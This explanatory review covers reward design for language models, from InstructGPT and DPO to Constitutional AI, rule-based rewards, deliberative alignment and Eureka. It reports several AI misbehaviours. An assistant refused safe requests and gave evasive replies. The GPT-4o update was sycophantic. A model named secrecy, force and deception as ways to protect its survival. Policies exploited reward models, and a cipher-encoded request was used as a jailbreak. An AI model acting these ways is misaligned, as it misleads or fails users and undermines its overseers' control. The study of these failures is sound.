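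Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT models' responses contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Social bias didn't improve. The reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard benchmarks. Mixing in ordinary next-word training largely reversed the drop, and worked better than raising the KL penalty. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training.

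### The instructions behind the comparisons

The raters in these projects applied written instructions rather than simply reporting their tastes. Each of these reward models therefore began as a specification in natural language, which the raters turned into comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a sentence or two of instructions for each robot task. Raters watching Hopper had to favour movement to the right and use height to break ties. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the first priority was standing upright, and that instruction worked better than the coded reward's bonus for staying upright. In Enduro, the standard instruction was to pass as many cars as possible, and a variant was to favour staying level with the other cars. The variant changed what the agent learned to do, but only after people had made about 1,300 new comparisons.

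Stiennon and colleagues gave raters longer instructions for summaries. They listed six qualities in rough order of importance (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and said there were no firm rules for trading them off. They also wrote a rubric for a separate evaluation in which raters scored summaries from 1 to 7. A summary that included any detail that was not in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. A language model could follow the same text today, and developers have since used models to make the comparisons too.

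For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues gave raters written definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples and rules for conflicts between them. For borderline cases, they asked raters "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". These instructions usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But when the team collected the reward model's training data, it had told raters to put helpfulness first. The raters therefore graded the policy on a different written specification from the one used to train it. The team says that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually does what the user asks even when that could cause harm, which is roughly the behavior the team had told raters to prefer in the training data.

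Some of the instructions to raters had unintended effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the raters' choices, the reward model and the policy together exaggerated a sensible instruction. Deleting the instruction would not have undone this, because it had already influenced the comparisons.

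Raters given the same instructions still disagreed. Those who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summary project, even the researchers agreed only 73% of the time, though this rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if every pair of summaries had the same gap in score, two raters choosing independently would agree 73% of the time at a gap of about 1.6.

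Disagreement among raters also limits what a reward model can achieve. In a test that split the raters into five groups, Ouyang's reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of an unseen group 69.6% of the time, so they had learned more than the habits of particular people. But the Bradley–Terry loss treats all disagreement as noise around one true score. If two groups want different things, the model averages their preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that the average may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

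### Optimising too far

A reward model that agrees with people about 70% of the time can still improve a policy a great deal, as one did for InstructGPT. But when Stiennon and colleagues kept optimising against their reward model, raters eventually liked the summaries less. Finding the point where more optimisation makes the output worse would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgments. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised policies against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

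They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

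The coefficient α sets how quickly the score climbs at first, β sets how strongly it bends back down, and each method has its own values. The best-of-*n* curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

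With a larger reward model, the policy could be optimized further before its gold score began to fall. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the model grew. For example, with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the gold score's peak from *d* = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training because it performed better at the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

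Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy will then score one point above average on gold, on average, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are much too long for readers.

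Adding a KL penalty, the usual remedy, did less than expected in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. Their set-up also leaves out one source of error, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas human raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

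Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much difference more comparisons make. The highest gold score they could reach grew with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only 40%. Their theory explains the result as a selection problem, because comparisons can identify good responses only among those they cover, and the expected best of many random draws grows at the same rate. The experiments selected among responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy or use human raters. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under either fit, collecting more comparisons does little to prevent overoptimisation, and Aouad and colleagues advise letting the policy move further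 only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

### Training without a separate reward model

InstructGPT's third stage needs four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that two are enough. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, whose weight is again β. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

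$$-\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π_ref(*y*|*x*)·exp(*r*/β) over every possible response, and makes the denominator a proper probability distribution. The expectation is now a KL divergence between the policy and that distribution. A divergence can't be negative and equals zero only when the two match, and the last term doesn't depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore

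$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model tilted by the reward. Nobody can compute it directly, because *Z* sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so β log *Z*(*x*) appears in both scores and cancels. Replacing the unknown best policy with the policy in training, π_θ, leaves each response with an implied score

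$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

and putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Computing this loss requires only the probabilities that the two language models assign to the responses. The policy acts as its own reward model, and its implied score for a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the other gives a gap of only 0.14 between their scores, or a predicted probability of 53% that the rater would choose as they did. A gap of 1 requires the ratio of their probabilities to grow by a factor of about 22,000, the same factor as in the tilted reference model.

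The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, any reward function can be put in this form by adding a constant that depends only on the prompt. Adding it doesn't change which choices the reward predicts or which policy is best, so nothing is lost by restricting rewards to this form. DPO relies on this freedom to shift rewards, which also made Bradley–Terry scores hard to interpret.

DPO looks like ordinary supervised training on pairs of responses. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, and the change is larger when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. When the two were compared directly, human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On the same comparison, GPT-4 picked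 DPO's summaries 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked about concision, so the prompt's wording changed which method won. The models trained with DPO and PPO had at most 6 billion parameters.

DPO is still in common use in 2026. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training, and Aouad and colleagues treat learning a reward implicitly, as DPO does, as one of the typical routes in post-training. They also cite later work that found the same rise and fall in quality with direct methods, so overoptimisation doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. DPO's main restriction is that it learns from pairs that somebody has already compared. It is well suited to a fixed set of human preferences. It has less to offer when a program or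 a judge can score any number of fresh attempts, and much of the growth in reinforcement learning since 2024 has been of that kind. (The single-score reward model has lost ground as well, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has replaced its own.)

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Contractors are slow and costly, but chatbot users rate answers for free. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on such ratings and finished rolling it out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

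OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the signals' relative weights shape the result. This resembles the weighted sums that engineers once wrote for robots, with learned scores in place of measured distances. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had already said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

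InstructGPT's raters had instructions to mark down misleading answers, but users pressing a thumbs-up button have no instructions and usually no second answer to compare. OpenAI's written specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the new thumbs-up signal measured whether people liked an answer, and nothing tied it to the specification. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT work and has since left OpenAI, responded that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", in a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

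The checks before launch had the same weakness. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users, but the measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on what it had been trained to do. The update also did well in OpenAI's other evaluations, but none of those required for launch tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch even when a model's metrics are good.

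OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the written instructions that ChatGPT's model receives before each conversation, late on the Sunday after the launch. This quickly reduced much of the harm. To remove the behaviour that the rewards had trained into the weights, OpenAI had to restore the previous model, which took about another day.

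## Written principles applied by a model, 2022 to 2024

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a language model one part of the human raters' job, deciding which of two responses is less harmful. They worked at Anthropic, which had trained an earlier assistant on human comparisons. Because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, that assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give canned replies for the rest of the conversation. Correcting this with human feedback would have required new instructions and new comparisons. There were already tens of thousands of comparisons, too many for anyone to read and summarize.

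### A constitution in place of raters

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and called them a constitution. They chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes and used them in two stages.

The first stage is supervised. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. In the team's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The team then instructs the model to critique what is harmful in its answer, and next to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revision advises against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The team ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

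The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve the harmlessness scores, though it made the revisions more varied.

In the second stage, the resulting model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge compares them. The judge reads the conversation, one principle drawn at random, the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One of the principles asks for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to A and B as the next token, rescales them to sum to one, and fits a learned reward model to them. If the judge gives A a probability of *p*, the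 Bradley–Terry loss for that pair becomes

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is smallest when the gap in scores, *r_A* − *r_B*, equals log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The target gap is therefore 0.41 when the judge's confidence is 60%, 1.39 when it is 80%, and 4.6 when it is 99%.

Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than rounding each one to 0 or 1. But when they let the judge reason step by step first, the judge usually named the better option in its reasoning, which pushed the probability close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more. With the narrower range, the target gap never exceeds 0.41. The principles describe which response is better but not by how much, so the team had to find the size of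 the gap by experiment.

People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons. The team combined 135,296 of these with 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, fitted one reward model to the mixture, and trained the policy against it in the usual way. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as substituting an AI proxy for the probability that a human prefers one response over another. The later steps stay the same, and a policy can exploit the reward model in the same ways.

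Crowdworkers evaluated the models by talking to pairs of them and choosing between their replies at each turn. The constitutional models, with 52 billion parameters, were significantly more harmless than models trained on human comparisons, and they were almost never evasive. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but had collected the human comparisons used for training before adopting that instruction. The human-feedback model therefore learned from one specification and was tested on another, as InstructGPT was. Some of the gap must come from the change of instruction rather than the change of rater. However, the team was able to train for the new preference without collecting new human comparisons of harmfulness, which was one of the reasons for trying the method.

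With too much training, the policy became harsh or fell back on stock phrases. Its responses to most hostile prompts included "you are valid, valued, and cared for", even when the prompt asked whether white people are superior. A judge applying the principle has some reason to reward this phrase, since a friendly and polite person might say it, but it makes little sense as a reply to almost everything. The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses, which seemed to help. Unlike with InstructGPT's hedging, a model could redo the comparisons, but the reward model and the policy still needed retraining.

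### How much a principle has to say

The 16 principles overlapped heavily, which raises the question of how many a judge needs. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) began with faults that ordinary human feedback had missed. When Kundu, Bai and colleagues asked a model trained for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, force and deception. They wrote four principles against each of five such traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and trained a reward model on comparisons an AI made using those principles. They then trained another on comparisons made using a constitution that said little more than "do what's best for humanity".

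The reward model based on the general principle was only slightly worse at penalising the five traits, but it was better at detecting ordinary harmful answers than a reward model trained on human comparisons. Crowdworkers found the policy trained against it almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the usual constitution, and the policy's answers expressed less desire for power. The result depended on scale, since only the larger models could recognise many of the subtler traits. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

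A principle this short works because the judge model has already learned many associations with the phrase "best for humanity". Kundu and colleagues see this as a serious drawback, because it leaves important questions of value to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment to legal interpretation, adds that the model will fill in the phrase's meaning from its training data and may favour the perspectives most common there, in ways that are hard to notice before deployment. Shortening the constitution moves more of the specification into the judge's weights, where nobody can read or edit it.

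### AI labels against human labels

*Constitutional AI* changed the rater, the instructions and the supervised training all at once. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google isolated the effect of the rater. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF uses AI feedback instead. The team trained reward models of the same size on human comparisons and on comparisons made by PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model. The team then trained a small policy against each reward model and asked people to evaluate the results.

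| Human evaluation | Supervised model | AI comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the supervised model's | – | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the supervised model's | – | 63% | 64% |
| Reply rated harmless | 64% | 88% | 76% |

The differences for summaries and helpful replies are not statistically significant, and when people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred each half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI comparisons cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human comparisons did no better than using human comparisons alone.

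The judge's choices matched the human ones on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement among people on the same dataset, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison is biased in the judge's favor.

In the same study, a judge prompt that essentially asked which summary was better gave 76.1% agreement with people. Detailed instructions like those written for human raters raised this to 77.4%, and asking the judge to explain its reasoning first raised it to 78.0%. For helpful replies, the detailed instructions made no real difference. Worked examples helped with harmlessness but not with summaries, where adding eight to the detailed prompt lowered agreement to 69.8%. The choice of judge mattered far more than any rewording. With the best prompt, agreement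 on summaries fell from 78.0% with the large model to 73.8% with the small one and 62.7% with the smallest.

One problem with small judge models was that their choice depended on which response came first. Lee and colleagues addressed this outside the prompt by running every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

### Using the judge's answer as the reward

All of these methods use the judge's answers to train a reward model, which then provides the reward for training the policy. The reward model learns from responses written by the initial policy, so its training data becomes less relevant as the policy changes. Developers can avoid this by using the judge's answer directly as the reward.

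In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function in three kinds of game. Their prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of what the agent just did, and a question asking whether this satisfies the objective. The agent receives a reward of 1 if GPT-3 answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no".

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A user might want an agent that rejects any offer below 30%, but the prompt gives only examples of good and bad decisions without stating the threshold. In a set of two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt names a standard goal, such as equality or the greatest total welfare, and gives no examples. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, the prompt shows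 three conversations and explains whether each displays the style the user wants, such as stubbornness.

The baseline for the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation was a small supervised model trained on the same examples. The baseline for the two-player games was GPT-3 without a statement of the objective.

| Task | Correct rewards: baseline | Correct rewards: GPT-3 | Agent accuracy: baseline | Agent accuracy: GPT-3 | Agent accuracy: true reward |
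|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the two-player games, the agents were much more accurate than the GPT-3 rewards that trained them. An agent has to learn only one of the several outcomes that can satisfy a goal, whereas Kwon and colleagues counted GPT-3's answer as wrong if it included a single bad outcome.

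GPT-3's advantage over the supervised model came largely from explanations. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the supervised model did about as well as GPT-3. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the supervised model, which could not take text as input, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average. A sentence explaining why a split was unfair helped GPT-3 as much as several more examples. In the negotiation task, the supervised model needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

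The method also worked for objectives that the researchers hadn't defined. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, some inventing their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious". Each person labelled and explained three conversations. They later rated agents trained on their examples at 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained with the labels reversed.

The researchers still had to write two parsers by hand for each game, one to turn the agent's behaviour into text and another to turn GPT-3's reply into a reward of 0 or 1, with no partial credit. This code no longer had to define stubbornness or fairness, but it did determine what GPT-3 was told about the agent's behaviour.

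Lee and colleagues tried a graded version on language tasks. They prompted a judge to rate each response from 1 to 10, but instead of taking the rating it would write, they averaged over all ten:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

If the judge gives a summary a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, the score is 7.1. A slightly better summary might get 7.3, but the difference would disappear if the judge answered "7" both times. The team rescaled the scores to a range of −1 to 1 and trained the policy on them.

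"RLAIF vs. RLHF" compared two ways of training a model to write summaries, both using the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. The direct method used the judge's scores as the reward, while the other used a reward model trained on the judge's comparisons. People preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time. In a test of the direct method on helpful replies, the judge and the initial policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's replies to the originals 66% of the time. So a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. The summary result is surprising because the smallest judge had matched human choices only 62.7% of the time. Presumably many of its errors favoured no particular kind of summary and averaged out over training, but a consistent bias would not average out. The direct method also needs the judge to score every response during training,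 whereas a reward model needs it only once, to label the data.

### Rules with fitted weights

A judge that gives a whole response a single score also determines how much each fault matters. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI on when and how a chatbot should refuse a request, took that decision away from the judge. Mu and colleagues thought a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left the judge too much discretion for this task. Human raters, meanwhile, filled gaps in their instructions with their own habits. Some favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

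Mu and colleagues started from a written policy that sorts requests into three groups: those the model should refuse briefly, those it should decline with empathy (such as requests for methods of self-harm), and those it should answer. They broke the policy into propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about a response, such as "Response contains a short apology". A judge model answers yes or no to one proposition at a time, and the probability of "yes" becomes a score between 0 and 1. They found that models were more accurate on these narrow questions than when applying the whole policy at once.

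Suppose a user asks for malware and the policy replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. Your request is reprehensible." The judge might give probabilities of 0.98 that the reply apologises, 0.99 that it refuses, 0.95 that it is judgmental and 0.01 that it complies. The researchers group responses into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To calculate the probability of each class, they multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescale the five products to sum to one. If an ideal refusal apologises, refuses, isn't judgmental and doesn't comply, its product here is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05 before rescaling.

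The propositions and classes give each response around 20 features, φ₁ to φ_N. The total reward adds a weighted sum of them to the score from a learned reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons of helpfulness alone:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts: an ideal one, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one. The written rules determine how these should rank. For each pair in which *y_a* should rank above *y_b*, the loss is

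$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

If the ideal refusal has a total of 2.0 and the judgmental one has 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the ideal refusal's total is at least one point higher. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The weights depend on the learned reward model as well as on the rules, because the total includes that model's score and the weights have to be large enough to offset it where it favors a harmful answer.

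The researchers also set the weights by hand, giving 1 to an ideal response, −1 to a disallowed one and evenly spaced values in between. With these weights, the trained policy refused in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time. When they multiplied all the weights by ten, the figure rose to 67.5%, and with fitted weights it was 76.7%. The wording of the rules was the same in all three runs. Both policies trained with hand-set weights also refused more safe requests than the one trained with fitted weights.

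| Part of the reward | Written in language | Set by numbers or code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which requests to refuse, and in what manner | – |
| Propositions | The statements and the judge prompts | Probability of "yes" |
| Classes | Which propositions each class requires | Multiplying and rescaling |
| Weights | The ranking that they should reproduce | Values fitted with a margin of 1 |
| Total | – | Sum with the learned reward model's score |
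| Training prompts | The requests | Ratio of harmful to safe requests |

The last row matters because a higher share of harmful requests in training made the policy safer but also quicker to refuse harmless ones.

As a baseline, Mu and colleagues trained a policy on safety comparisons made by human raters who had worked with similar instructions for months. Members of the research team then evaluated responses without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

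| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with the rules had the best balance but was not the safest. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 96.0% of its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human comparisons and 69.3% for the one trained only to be helpful. The same propositions were used for both the training reward and these measurements, but two other automatic filters ranked the models in the same order.

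An earlier version of the human-feedback baseline had refused every safe request in the evaluation. The raters' instructions left out how many of the comparisons for safe requests should include a refusal, and only a third included one, so the reward model barely learned that refusing a safe request is bad. The researchers repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50. A rule avoids this problem because it lowers the policy's reward whenever the policy refuses a safe request during training.

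To write the judge prompts, Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand, then repeatedly ran each prompt on them, read the mistakes and reworded the prompt. They describe instructing human raters, with weekly audits and clarifications, as a form of prompt tuning too. But a reworded judge prompt applies at once to all the data, while a new instruction to raters may mean throwing old labels away. Rewording could not make up for a weak judge model, and average accuracy on the propositions fell from 93.6% with their largest model to 74.8% with the next size down. The approach suits faults that are easy to name, so for essay quality they suggest using rules for points such as avoiding slang and human comparisons for overall coherence.

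### Rules that the policy learns to recall

A model trained with rule-based rewards gets higher scores for following the rules, but it is never shown their text and has to infer them from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method, developed by Melody Guan and colleagues for the company's o-series models, that teaches the models the text of the rules. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

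The developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then give it a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and it writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples. Next, they delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers from the request alone. To do this well, the model has to learn the policy's contents. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to supply the reward.

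| Stage | What the policy reads | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | Request and safety policy | Example and safety policy |
| Supervised training | Request only, with reasoning that cites the safety policy as the target | – |
| Reinforcement learning | Request only | Response and safety policy |
| Use by customers | Request only | – |

In Constitutional AI, the model read the principles while it revised its answers, but Bai and colleagues kept only the revisions for training. Deliberative alignment also keeps the reasoning that connects the rule to the answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to pay for something without leaving a trail for the police. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, notes that the cipher is probably an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses.

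OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. By contrast, rule-based rewards had reduced refusals but also slightly reduced safety. Because o1 also reasoned better in general than the other three models, the comparison with them doesn't show how much the policy text contributed.

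*STAIR* (2025) gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison on open models. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, deliberative alignment raised the score for safe responses to plainly worded harmful requests from 0.56 to 0.98, where 1 is best. Scores on two kinds of jailbreak rose from 0.30 to 0.58 and from 0.36 to 0.59, and accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed. For OpenO1, the gains against jailbreaks were much smaller, from 0.34 to 0.38 and from 0.35 to 0.44. Training on written rules evidently helps most when a request is easy to recognise as one the rules cover.

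*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) classes both Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as methods with fixed principles, and contrasts them with later rubrics written for individual prompts. Deliberative alignment is arguably in between, since the developers select the policy text to suit the category of request.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, considers the method excellent for teaching a model a fixed set of rules but alarming as a main strategy for aligning more capable models. It doesn't help developers choose good rules, and it would prevent deception only as far as the written rules forbid it. Mowshowitz thinks relying on it would probably end in disaster, a prediction that tests of refusals and jailbreaks can't confirm or rule out. The narrower concern about errors in the training loop is easier to check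 against OpenAI's description. The model writes the training examples with the safety policy in view, and the judge uses the same policy to filter them and later to assign rewards. If the policy contains a mistake, all three steps will reinforce it, and people compare the results with their own judgment only after training.

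## Language models that write the reward code, 2023 to 2026

A language model judge has to read every response it scores. This is affordable for a chatbot, but an agent in a simulator takes millions of steps, and each may need a reward. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) estimate that a GPT-4 call costs roughly 1 to 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds, while a simple reward function runs in microseconds. At one cent a call, scoring 50 million steps would cost half a million dollars. Researchers have therefore tried calling the language model only occasionally, to write the reward program. A person describes the goal in words, the model translates the description into code, and the code computes the rewards.

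Almost all of the evidence comes from simulated robots and other control problems. A simulator already holds the position and speed of every object, so a program can simply read them. A summary comes with no variable for whether it adds facts, so a generated program would have much the same trouble as the hand-written one that gave "the" full marks. (Developers have since had models write small programs for individual items on a checklist.)

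### Eureka's search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks, such as passing an object from one robot hand to another. Their search works like this:

1. The prompt contains a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code tells GPT-4 which variables it can use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
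2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward programs independently. Some of them crash, but for every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains a policy on each working candidate. A fitness function *F*, which is a coded measure of success, then scores each policy.
4. The system keeps the candidate with the highest *F* and turns its training record into text. Each program reports its components separately, so the text lists how every component changed during training, along with *F*. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
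5. GPT-4 reads the best program and the reflection, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the search returns the program with the highest *F*. If *A*(*R*) is the policy that training produces from reward *R*, the search is looking for

$$\max_{R}\; F\big(A(R)\big)$$

The team ran the whole search five times for each task, which makes up to 400 candidate programs.

In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. GPT-4's first program added a rotation term to a distance term. Later edits changed the shape of the distance term and added a penalty for spinning too fast. The final program weights rotation at 0.5 and distance at 0.3, and subtracts the penalty with a weight of 0.2. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on the same kind of weighted sum for the backflip, but here GPT-4 proposes the weights and training runs test them.

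Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's did as well or better on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 83% overall, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which makes the result more impressive. But Eureka chose its programs using the same *F* used in the comparison, and an expert is unlikely to have tried 400 versions.

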